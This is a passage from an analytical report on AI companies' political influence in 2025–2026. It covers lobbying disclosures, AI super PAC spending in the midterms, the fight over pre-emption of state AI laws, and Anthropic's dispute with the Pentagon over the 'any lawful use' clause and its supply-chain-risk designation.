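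The form also has no place for the dates of meetings, the officials who attended or the arguments anyone made. Anthropic still disclosed far more than the minimum accepted in practice. In the U.S. Senate's *LD-2 Disclosure Form* (2026), OpenAI's entire description of its computing issues for the last quarter of 2025 was "Artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright". It names no bills, although the Act requires bill numbers as far as practicable.

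### Money in the 2026 midterms

A corporation cannot give money directly to a candidate for Congress. Instead, companies and executives use several kinds of organisation to influence elections. An ordinary political action committee (PAC) collects limited, voluntary contributions from people such as a company's employees and gives them to candidates. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited amounts, usually on advertising, but it may not give money to candidates or coordinate its advertising with them. Some nonprofits also take part in politics and often do not have to name their donors. Federal contractors may not contribute to political committees, including super PACs, but their executives may give their own money.

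The main AI groups had different backers and aims:

| Group | Backers | Money | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman; and others | More than $100 million in commitments when it started in August 2025 | Prevent state AI rules and defeat lawmakers who promote them |
| Public First Action and its allied super PACs | Anthropic, among others | $40 million from Anthropic | Elect candidates who favour AI safeguards |
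| American Technology Excellence Project and Meta California | Meta | "Tens of millions of dollars" pledged | Support candidates who favour the technology industry in state elections |
| AnthroPAC | Anthropic's employees | At most $5,000 per person a year | Give to candidates of both parties |

*What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the first group's aim. Earle (2026) reports in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* that Anthropic made two $20 million payments to Public First Action, the second in late July. Some lawmakers told Earle they suspected the company of using safety rules to hold back its competitors. The details of Meta's groups come from Issue One, and those of AnthroPAC from Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

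Election spending quickly outgrew lobbying. Anthropic's $40 million was more than five times what it reported spending on federal lobbying from the start of 2024 to June 2026. By July 2026 the AI industry had committed at least $265 million through super PACs, according to Quartz (2026). Chenoweth (2026) reports in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* that groups on both sides spent not only on federal races but also on the state elections that decide who writes many of the AI laws in question.

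Leading the Future and Public First spent $50.7 million on primaries, $21.3 million of it to support or oppose Alex Bores in the Democratic primary for a Manhattan congressional seat. These figures come from Sledge's analysis of campaign finance records in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, had written the state's RAISE Act, which regulates frontier AI developers. Public First Action gave $3 million to a PAC that backed him, while Leading the Future attacked him, so people and companies tied to two competing labs funded opposite sides of the race.

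Bores lost to Micah Lasher in June, the result Leading the Future wanted. It is hard to tell how much the group's advertisements contributed, since both sides spent heavily and voters had other reasons to prefer one Democrat to another. The group had set out to discourage other politicians from regulating AI, but Bores told The Intercept that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

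Leading the Future was more cautious about the general election. By 26 October it had spent $7.4 million on those races and reported having $34 million left. By Sledge's count, only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future had also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules. The super PAC did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

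In November the Democrats won control of Congress. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes some of the results to voters' anger about AI data centres and concludes that the industry's super PACs struggled to turn money into victories. Most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost, and so did the super PACs' largest general election bet, in South Carolina, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Public First called the outcome "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

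Public First had an interest in that interpretation. Republicans did badly overall, so many of these candidates might have lost regardless of what the AI groups did. A super PAC may also spend most where its candidate is already in trouble, which makes its spending look less effective than it was. The results show that the industry could not secure a friendly Congress through spending in a bad year for its preferred candidates, but they are much weaker evidence that its advertisements had no effect.

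Executives and companies also gave to causes connected with President Trump. Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., the main super PAC supporting Trump. Google, Meta and Nvidia had earlier given $1 million each to the fund for the January 2025 inauguration, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had personally given the same amount. Unlike Leading the Future's spending, these gifts were not tied to a candidate's record on AI. They could buy goodwill or access, or express a donor's political views, and public records don't reliably show which.

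### The fight over state AI laws

Federal pre-emption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same subject, is a useful test of what this spending achieves, because the companies made clear requests and Congress held recorded votes. Supporters argue that a lab cannot reasonably follow dozens of different state rules. Opponents fear that Congress would remove the states' protections without equally strong replacements.

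In March 2025, OpenAI and Google both asked for pre-emption in response to the White House's public request for comments on its AI plan. OpenAI proposed relief from state AI bills for labs that work voluntarily with the federal government. Google wanted a federal law to override state rules on frontier models. These submissions are among the clearest statements of what the companies wanted. Neither was a lobbying contact under the Act, because both answered a public request for comments.

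In May the House of Representatives passed, by one vote, a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Amodei opposed the provision in a newspaper essay, arguing that it was too blunt and that Congress should first require labs to be open about their safety testing. The Senate removed the provision on 1 July by 99 votes to one. In the autumn, supporters tried and failed to attach pre-emption of state AI laws to the annual defence bill.

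President Trump took up the cause himself in December 2025 with an executive order. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so he used indirect pressure. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify the laws it considered too burdensome, and he threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws. He also asked for a legislative proposal that Congress could pass.

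States kept legislating. California's law on frontier AI took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. In July 2026, Stan still described blocking state rules as the super PACs' main purpose. By then, supporters of pre-emption had won the President's help but lost every important Senate vote.

The industry's spending may not have caused the executive order. Trump's advisers already wanted light regulation of AI, and donors tend to give to politicians who agree with them. The Senate's defeat of the ten-year ban is also hard to attribute to Anthropic's influence, because many Republican governors and state attorneys general opposed the ban, as did child safety groups.

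The order of events adds to the difficulty. Leading the Future started in August 2025, the month after the Senate vote, so its spending cannot have affected that vote. The defeat may well have been a reason for creating it. In such a case, more spending is a sign that a company is losing an argument in Washington. Anthropic's lobbying on supply chain risk also came after the Pentagon's threat.

Campaigners' accounts often don't address whether spending caused a political outcome. Issue One reports that the White House intervened to spare Zuckerberg and Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, from testifying at a Senate hearing planned for July 2026, and concludes that the companies' access "has also bought protection". Even if the White House did intervene, the companies' spending may not have been the reason. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action,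 told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Most of it may be, but Anthropic's $40 million went to the side that supports regulation.

Industry influence on the June 2026 executive order on frontier models is easier to trace than usual because a rejected draft became public. OpenAI backed the order and worked on it with the White House, according to the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group. The rejected draft set the early access period at 90 days, some industry officials wanted 14, and the signed order limits it to 30. This suggests the companies helped shorten the period, although some government officials may have wanted the same for their own reasons.

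## Public criticism and private persuasion

Labs also try to influence the government through public essays, interviews and statements. In the year before its designation, Anthropic tried to persuade the government both publicly and privately, and officials publicly criticised the company.

### Inside and outside lobbying

Political scientists call private persuasion "inside lobbying". A company meets officials or their staff, gives them information and bargains over wording. "Outside lobbying" puts pressure on officials through the public. In *Outside Lobbying* (1998), Ken Kollman says its two purposes are to show officials that voters already care about an issue and to make more voters care. Chief executives who publish essays are doing a mild form of outside lobbying, since they don't ask readers to call their member of Congress.

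People who study or practise lobbying disagree about how public criticism affects private persuasion. On one view, publicity strengthens a private request because an official who could ignore a company in a meeting has to consider the voters who agree with it. A company that has committed itself in public also cannot easily back down, which makes its refusal more credible.

The other view is that publicity deprives a company of the access its private requests depend on. Wyn Grant, who studied British pressure groups in the 1970s, described a bargain in which groups that the government regularly consulted accepted limits on their public behaviour. Officials are more willing to share drafts and admit doubts when they expect people to be discreet. If a company criticises a cabinet secretary in the press, the secretary may also find it hard to give way without seeming to lose.

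The best evidence of how going public affects a lab's dealings with officials would come from two labs that made the same request to the same officials, one in public and one in private. Without such a pair, the order of events provides some evidence. If publicity reduces access, officials should start holding fewer meetings and offering stricter terms after a public statement, not before it. If publicity helps, officials should afterwards concede something they had previously refused. But companies often go public because private talks are already failing, so bad results can follow publicity that did no harm.

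### Officials' complaints in 2025

Anthropic's disagreements with the Trump administration were public by mid-2025, when Amodei opposed the ten-year ban on state AI laws. But that July the company welcomed the White House's AI Action Plan, especially its measures on infrastructure, federal use of AI and safety testing, while still asking for strict export controls and transparency rules.

By September, officials were complaining about Anthropic's restrictions on the use of Claude. *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models' use* (Albergotti, 2025) cited two senior officials who said the company had turned down requests from contractors working for federal law enforcement. Its policy against domestic surveillance limited what the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement could do with Claude. In some cases Claude was the only leading model cleared for top secret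 work, so the contractors had no ready substitute. One official said Anthropic was in effect passing moral judgment on how law enforcement agencies do their jobs.

The officials also worried that Anthropic used vague terms and enforced them selectively, according to its politics. The complaint about vagueness had merit, because the policy did not define domestic surveillance for law enforcement. OpenAI, by contrast, prohibited "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", which implied that legally authorised monitoring was acceptable. The suspicion of political bias had less support, since Albergotti's article gives no example of selective enforcement and the policy had been in effect for a long time.

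These complaints suggest that refusing contractors' requests was enough to annoy the administration, even without public criticism of the Pentagon. Publicity may still have contributed, since Anthropic was on what Albergotti called a "splashy media tour" of Washington and the White House expected loyalty from the companies it had championed. In the same month, Crouse (2025) wrote in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Distances Company From Trump Administration* that Anthropic stood out from its competitors by keeping its distance from the President in public.

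The most prominent attack came on 14 October, when David Sacks, a venture capitalist and the White House's "AI czar", wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sacks was responding to Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, who had shared an essay about being "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, publicly sided with Anthropic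 (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

A week after Sacks's post, Amodei (2025) answered the criticism, without naming Sacks, in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He quoted Vice President JD Vance with approval, listed the company's government contracts, and mentioned a good conversation with Trump at an energy summit in Pennsylvania. He said that Anthropic had opposed only one provision of the President's budget bill, the ban on state AI laws. He also denied that Claude was unusually biased, citing a study by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, that found an earlier Claude model less politically biased than most of its competitors.

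The statement was public, but much of it read like an attempt to repair a private relationship. Six weeks later, on 4 December, Amodei met administration officials and senators of both parties in Washington. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* (Jones, 2025) reports that they discussed AI policy and export controls, and that a company spokesperson called the talks "productive and substantive". Anthropic and the Pentagon also met that day to negotiate a contract. Anthropic had therefore kept its access after months of open disagreement, although the administration still thought the company was slowing the US in its race with China.

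### Testing the charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture usually means that an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates instead of the public. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that companies often want regulation because it can keep new rivals out. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss count regulation as captured only if it repeatedly favours the industry over the public interest and the industry intended this and worked for it.

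The White House was attacking Anthropic, so the company had clearly not captured it. But Sacks accused Anthropic of pursuing a strategy of regulatory capture, which it could have done without succeeding. His accusation holds only if Anthropic exaggerates the dangers of AI, supports rules that would burden its rivals more than itself, and stands to gain from those rules.

Anthropic's leaders seem to believe their warnings about the danger of AI. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". Liron Shapira, a commentator who thinks Anthropic makes the problem worse by building AI, accepted that its employees are genuinely worried. Amodei has criticised AI "doomerism" for exaggerated language, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic CEO warns humanity may not be ready for advanced AI* (2026).

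Sincere people can overestimate a danger, so later events are a better test of their warnings. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities in 2026, including some in every major operating system and web browser. By June, the administration's export controls and its order on frontier models showed that it took at least the cybersecurity risk seriously. These events do not settle whether Anthropic is right about more distant dangers, such as AI systems that people cannot control.

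**Would the rules burden rivals more?** The October 2025 dispute was about California's SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. Amodei replied that Anthropic had supported this exemption to protect start-ups and had proposed an early version of it. Since small companies are exempt, the law seems unlikely to harm many of them.

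The effect on large rivals is less obvious. A safety protocol costs roughly the same to write whatever the company's size, so the expense is a smaller burden for Google than for Anthropic. But a lab that already publishes a protocol has little new to do. Anthropic had published one since 2023, which would give it an advantage over a competitor without one, though OpenAI and Google had also published theirs.

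The federal rules that Anthropic (2026) proposed in June would be more demanding. They would apply to developers that train models using more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual calculations) and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A well-funded start-up could therefore fall under the rules before it had any revenue to pay for compliance. Few start-ups spend that much, but those that do are likely to be Anthropic's direct competitors. The proposal therefore supports Sacks's suspicion better than SB 53 does, although Anthropic published it eight months after his post. The rules would also bind Anthropic, and they would give the government legal authority to block dangerous models, including Anthropic's.

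A reputation for safety can attract cautious customers, and Shapira argued that Anthropic benefits from framing safety as a problem. Amodei answered that harming start-ups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them use Claude. His reply addresses the accusation about start-ups better than the one about rivals, because the rivals that stricter rules might hold back train their own models instead of building products on Claude.

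Anthropic's clearest commercial interest may be in limits on selling advanced chips to China, which Sacks did not mention in his post. The limits slow the Chinese developers that compete with Anthropic, and Nvidia bears much of the cost. Amodei points out that Anthropic gave up significant revenue by refusing to sell its services to companies under Chinese control. He also argues that the limits protect national security, which they could do while also helping Anthropic.

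Anthropic later estimated that the Pentagon's full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Those losses do little to refute the charge, because they came from a dispute over usage limits and are weak evidence of what the company expected to gain from SB 53.

Anthropic probably expects to do fairly well under the rules it supports, as companies that support rules usually do. That doesn't show that it invented or inflated a danger to get them. The claim that it was "principally responsible" for state regulation is the weakest part of the charge, because the ban on state AI laws had many other opponents, including Republican governors and almost the whole Senate.

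### From the January essay to the leaked memo

Both sides argued publicly about military AI in January 2026. Hegseth's 9 January memorandum on "any lawful use" included the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

On 26 January Amodei published "The Adolescence of Technology", an essay of about 20,000 words on the risks of powerful AI. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, found its remedies more interesting than its warnings. The important part for the Pentagon was Amodei's argument that democracies should use AI for defence but avoid uses that would make them resemble autocracies. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that he ruled out domestic mass surveillance and propaganda without exception. He considered autonomous weapons a harder case and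 worried mainly that they could leave too few "fingers on the button". Some critics again accused Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition, while others pointed to its $200 million Pentagon contract.

News reports in January and February described both sides' positions in the contract talks, citing people familiar with the matter. They also quoted Hegseth as saying that the Department would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars". On 12 February Amodei discussed surveillance and autonomous weapons in an interview with the New York Times. Emails in the court record show that he and Under Secretary Michael both complained about "noise" around the talks. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Amodei was also unhappy with public remarks by "senior administration officials".

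Amodei made his most direct public appeal on 26 February, two days after Hegseth's ultimatum. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) began with the company's military work. In it, he accepted that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions. Hegseth had threatened both to designate Anthropic a security risk and to use the Defense Production Act, which could force the company to supply Claude as essential to national security. Amodei called these threats "inherently contradictory", DW reported.

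Officials answered with personal attacks. Fortune (2026) reported on 27 February that the Pentagon had called Amodei a liar with a God complex. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune that the contract language the Department sent overnight had made "virtually no progress" on the main issues. That afternoon Trump described Anthropic as a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY", and Hegseth accused it of "arrogance and betrayal". According to Ma (2026), Amodei soon told CBS News that the company was patriotic, but he would not give up its red lines.

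Hegseth threatened Anthropic with designation two days before Amodei's statement, so the statement cannot explain the threat. The threat did follow several weeks of press coverage. In his memorandum of 2 March, which sets out the Pentagon's reasons for the designation, Michael complained that Anthropic had used the talks for its "own public relations" and had behaved "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". This is direct evidence that going public damaged goodwill towards Anthropic. However, the government told the district court that it would have assessed the same risk if Anthropic had refused the contract term without public comment. The two courts disagreed on the legal question of whether the criticism caused the designation.

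Private talks continued even after the designation. On the morning of 4 March, Michael sent Amodei updated contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here". The same day, The Information published a memo that Amodei had sent to Anthropic's staff on 27 February, within hours of the President's order and the announcement of OpenAI's Pentagon deal.

In the memo, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater" and called much of what OpenAI and the Department had said about the deal "straight up lies". *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he also called OpenAI's staff "gullible". He thought the Department disfavoured Anthropic because the company supported AI regulation, kept to its red lines and had not supported Trump.

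The leak of the memo cannot have prompted Hegseth's formal determination, which he signed on 3 March, the day before the leak. The district court also found nothing to suggest that officials knew of the memo when he signed. These findings contradict part of a common account, in which the leak lost Anthropic its chance of a settlement. *Anthropic's Amodei grows up on the job* (Albergotti, 2026) cites people involved in the discussions who said the White House had been looking for a way to calm the dispute. In this account, the memo infuriated officials and encouraged them to go ahead with the designation.

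The leak may still have ended the negotiations. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it had put them at risk, and the email exchange in the court record stops on 4 March. But Anthropic also received its designation letter that day and decided to sue, which could have ended the talks without any leak. The memo is also a poor test of outside lobbying, because Amodei wrote it for his own employees. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei apologised for the memo's tone, said it did not reflect his "careful or considered views", and denied that Anthropic had leaked it.

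Michael continued his public criticism on the *All-In* podcast on 6 March. He said that Boeing was welcome to use Claude to build commercial jets but not fighter jets, because he did not trust the outputs of a model whose makers were "so wedded to their own policy preferences".

Some evidence suggests that publicity helped Anthropic too. Albergotti reports that its refusal drew an outpouring of support, including chalk messages outside its headquarters, and that the company briefly seemed to have the upper hand. Protect Democracy's *Safeguarding frontier AI labs’ guardrails from government overreach* (2026) reports that more than 30 former defence officials and technology policy leaders also asked Congress to investigate the threatened designation. This support may have made the White House more willing to settle, but it had a reason to settle anyway because the military needed Claude. The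 public pressure did not win Anthropic the contract terms it wanted.

### Advocacy after the designation

Anthropic kept campaigning for regulation after Amodei's apology. In June, while it was suing the administration, it publicly proposed binding rules, but the administration's order that month kept early testing voluntary.

Officials' responses to Anthropic depended on what they needed from it. In April, while the Pentagon was defending the designation in court, White House officials discussed Mythos with Amodei. Trump said that month that Anthropic was "shaping up" and that a deal with the Pentagon was possible, according to a CNBC headline cited by trade associations that supported the company in court. The White House later included Anthropic in its plans for testing models and in its voluntary accord.

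Anthropic regained access to the White House while it was still criticising government policy, which is evidence against the view that public criticism shuts companies out. This was probably because Mythos was useful for cybersecurity and officials needed to understand its risks. The Pentagon, which had other suppliers, did not change its position. A company can perhaps criticise the government more without losing access if officials badly want its product and cannot easily replace it.

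OpenAI's public position was closer to the government's. It defended its Pentagon deal and backed the June order it had worked on. That combination of public support and private influence carries little risk, but it does not show how officials would have treated OpenAI if it had objected.

### Labs that objected quietly or not at all

At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable" but that the Department had many other vendors who had "never raised" them. If he was right, those vendors had not objected even in private. But he was bargaining, and the vendors' talks with the Department are mostly not public, so his remark is weak evidence of what they had said.

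Google is the clearest example of a quieter approach. Albergotti wrote in September 2025 that larger rivals such as Google had "quietly backed off" attempts to enforce progressive politics through their corporate policies. Google later gained access to the Pentagon's classified networks, and officials did not attack it publicly as they did Anthropic. But Google also accepted terms that Anthropic refused, so its better treatment may have come from its silence, its agreement to those terms, or both.

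Nearly 900 employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter asking their leaders to "stand together" and refuse the Pentagon's demands on surveillance and autonomous killing, according to Newswav. The letter shows that staff did not all agree with the companies' acceptance of the government's terms.

The chipmaker Nvidia disagreed with the government more openly and still did well. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, discussed chip exports with Trump and Republican lawmakers in the week of Amodei's December visit. He also told reporters that restrictions on sales to China had not slowed China's progress. Jones reports that Nvidia had recently won permission to resume selling its H20 chip there in return for giving the US government 15% of the revenue.

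Nvidia's case suggests that officials can tolerate public disagreement over policy when a company offers them something in return. Huang wanted the government to allow more sales and would give it a share of the proceeds, while Amodei wanted it to give up control over how it used a product it had bought. Officials would have found Huang's request easier to grant even if both men had used the same tone.

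### Whether other companies fell silent

A chilling effect occurs when people avoid lawful speech because they fear punishment. It is hard to document because companies seldom announce that they decided not to publish a criticism. In the Anthropic case, most of the evidence comes from amicus briefs, which people outside a lawsuit file to inform or persuade the court.

Four technology trade associations, including TechNet and the Information Technology Industry Council, filed briefs for Anthropic in both courts. In April, Industry Trade Associations (2026) told the D.C. Circuit that companies would "rationally recalculate" whether government work was worth the risk. They added that their members wanted to exercise their First Amendment rights without unlawful interference. In their June brief to the district court, Industry Trade Associations (2026) warned that federal procurement was becoming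 "contingent on political favor rather than the rule of law".

The briefs are good evidence that contractors were worried, but much weaker evidence that any of them stopped speaking out. The associations named no company that had withdrawn a criticism or decided not to make one. They mostly argued about the cost of removing Claude from products and the fear that a disagreement over contract terms could end in a blacklisting. Those fears might make a company negotiate less aggressively without changing what it says about public policy. The associations were also arguing for one side, and many of their members use Claude.

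ACT (2026), another trade association, told the district court that its members, which are smaller companies, could not afford to replace their AI tools "whenever a particular vendor falls out of favor with the current administration". If so, a small firm, even one with no political opinions of its own, might avoid a supplier that criticises the government. The supplier would then lose customers for its criticism, which could discourage other suppliers from speaking out.

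Joint briefs give companies some protection, because a contractor can object through its association without signing anything itself. But companies did this long before 2026, so doing it here does not prove they were afraid.

Employees of rival labs took a greater personal risk. On 9 March, 37 Google and OpenAI employees, by Gizmodo's count, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. They included Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*. They signed in their personal capacities, not on behalf of their companies. They wrote that the government's action "harms public debate on the risks and benefits of AI", according to Business Today (2026). They also agreed with Anthropic that current AI systems cannot safely handle fully autonomous lethal targeting.

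The signatories know the field and were supporting a competitor, which gives their technical opinion some weight. The brief is less convincing as evidence of a chilling effect, because the signatories were criticising the government under their own names. They could still be right about colleagues who decided not to sign, or about companies with more to lose than a well-known scientist, but the brief cannot show how many such colleagues or companies there are.

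Judge Lin relied on briefs from trade associations and AI employees when she found that the government's measures threatened to chill speech. The legal test is whether such measures would discourage a person of ordinary firmness from speaking, so Anthropic did not have to show that anyone had stopped speaking. The government did not dispute this part of the test. Her finding therefore establishes that the measures were severe enough to deter critics, but not how many they deterred.

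Anthropic kept speaking publicly, as its June proposals show. But it had already received the penalty and was fighting it in court, so it had less to lose by speaking than a contractor that still hoped to avoid a penalty.

Some supporters of the government would welcome more caution from contractors. In April the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, filed a brief arguing that private companies should not "dictate the terms of war" to the United States (O'Neill, 2026, *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*). On this view, a company that drops its restrictions on lawful military use has simply accepted that elected leaders make military decisions. Dropping restrictions is different from no longer criticising those decisions, which means giving up a part in public debate. But it is hard to do one without the other when a lab's contract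 terms express its views about what AI should not do.

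## The "any lawful use" clause and the charge of a veto

The Department of War accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations. How fair the accusation is depends partly on the kind of limit involved, because some limits give a lab much more power over its customer than others do.

### Contract terms, trained refusals and technical controls

A usage limit in a contract is a promise by the customer. If the customer breaks it, the lab can complain, end the contract or sue, but the model keeps working. A trained refusal is part of the model and takes effect wherever the model runs, even if nobody at the lab knows about the request. Technical controls run alongside the model, such as monitoring software that can flag or block a request. A lab that hosts the model can also replace it or cut off the service.

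Claude Gov came with contract terms and trained refusals, but Anthropic had no technical control over it after deployment. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the D.C. Circuit, the company can influence how Claude works for the Department only before the Department deploys it.

The effects of training are harder to predict than those of a contract. According to the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic has disabled Claude from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. It also trains Claude to follow a "constitution" of general principles, including respect for privacy and political freedom. Users can easily predict that Claude will refuse to help make a nerve agent, but not how it will apply a principle such as privacy to an unfamiliar intelligence task. At the hearing in May 2026, Judge Gregory Katsas said that the model "might not work in ways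 the government wants it to work", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic had reduced this problem, but not removed it, by training Claude Gov to handle classified material that the commercial model might refuse.

An "any lawful use" clause in a contract permits the customer to try any lawful task, but it does not make the model perform it. If Anthropic had agreed to the clause, Claude would still have refused the tasks it was trained to refuse until the company trained a new model.

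### The memorandum of 9 January 2026

Hegseth made the clause a general requirement in the Department of War's AI strategy (2026), a memorandum dated 9 January. The Department issued two other memoranda the same day, and the three together set an "AI-first" agenda for the military, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a guide for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight.

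Most of the strategy is about speed. Hegseth wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release and made this a main criterion for buying them. He launched seven projects. One would develop AI agents for work ranging from planning campaigns to carrying out the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is imperfect when a model does not behave as people intend.

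The clause appears near the end, in the passage on "responsible AI". Hegseth wrote that the Department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every Department contract for AI services. He also ordered benchmarks for "model objectivity", to keep out models with what he called ideological "tuning".

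The memorandum contains no standard wording for the clause and does not specify who decides whether a use is lawful. In practice the Department's own lawyers would usually decide, because courts rarely hear about a military operation before it happens. Hegseth also ordered officials to align all existing Department AI policy with the strategy. Some safeguards on military AI are Department policies, so the order could affect what counts as a permitted use.

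The Department had been making the same demand of Anthropic since September 2025. The memorandum extended it to every supplier, which probably left Michael, the Department's negotiator, less room to make an exception for one.

### The negotiations

Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) treats the Anthropic dispute as a return to the tensions between military officials and AI developers over Project Maven. Google decided to leave that military AI programme in 2018 after its employees protested.

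The talks with Anthropic began over GenAI.mil, a platform that gives the Department's three million personnel access to AI models. The Department asked for a clause allowing it, its contractors and its subcontractors "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei and Michael then exchanged emails and draft wording from 4 December to 4 March.

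Anthropic argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that an error could kill American service members or civilians. It also thought AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address, and it had a technical worry that Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". In an email of 15 January, Amodei wrote that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that the company was not second-guessing the Department's expertise in running operations.

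Anthropic also had a reason for the limits that did not depend on testing. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the company held that removing them would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". A concern about reliability can go away if a later model passes demanding tests, which the Department could reasonably ask to run itself, but a founding principle is less likely to change. Officials therefore had some reason to doubt that a better model would end the disagreement, at least over surveillance.

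Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Department switch suppliers if it wanted to, which is hard to reconcile with Hegseth's later charge that Anthropic was trying to "strong-arm" the military. But even with that help, the Department would still have depended on Claude in the short term, because moving classified work to another model takes months.

At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and said, by Anthropic's account, that he "would love to work with" the company. He also said that the Department's other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over it. He then gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If Anthropic refused, the Department would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Department, its partners or any other agency. Hegseth warned that the Department might instead use the Defense Production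 Act to obtain Claude without the limits.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President require companies to accept contracts needed for national defence and to fill them before other orders. It is uncertain whether this power covers the terms on which a company licenses software. The government could argue that it was only ordering a product Anthropic already sold, and Anthropic could reply that it had never sold Claude to anyone for these two uses. An order to retrain Claude without its refusals would have gone further, because Anthropic would have had to make a new product. Hegseth never invoked the Act against Anthropic, so no court had to decide the question.

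Amodei called the two threats contradictory because one treated Claude as a danger and the other treated it as essential. They do not strictly conflict, since a buyer can depend on a supplier it distrusts. But under the Defense Production Act, Anthropic would have kept training the models the Department used, and an official who expected sabotage would hardly want to force the company to keep supplying them. The threat to use the Act is easier to understand if Hegseth objected mainly to the contract terms.

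Anthropic refused on 26 February. Amodei wrote in his public statement that the company had never objected to particular military operations or tried to limit the use of its technology "in an ad hoc manner". The next day, the President issued his order and Hegseth announced the designation.

Even then the two sides kept exchanging drafts. In his email of 4 March, Michael told Amodei they were "very close", thanked him for sending a draft quickly, and said that he had reviewed the matter with the Department's lawyers and was "running out of time". The email shows that Michael thought the right contract wording could settle the dispute, even though he had just described Anthropic as an unacceptable risk. It is unclear from the email which side had moved.

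### The veto argument

Announcing the designation, Hegseth wrote that Anthropic's true aim was to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". In his memorandum of 2 March, Michael complained that the company's terms would constrain the Department "beyond what is in the law". Together with the arguments of the government's supporters, these statements amount to an argument with four premises:

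1. Elected officials, and the people they appoint, decide how the military fights.
2. The law already limits what those officials may do.
3. A supplier that adds limits of its own gains a say in military operations.
4. The military cannot accept such a say in war.

If all four are true, the Department should use a model only if it may use it for every lawful purpose.

**Elected officials decide how the military fights.** Voters can remove a President and Congress can refuse to pay for a war, but the public has no such power over the head of an AI company. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues that the terms of war belong to "those most accountable to the American people", not to "profit-seeking corporations".

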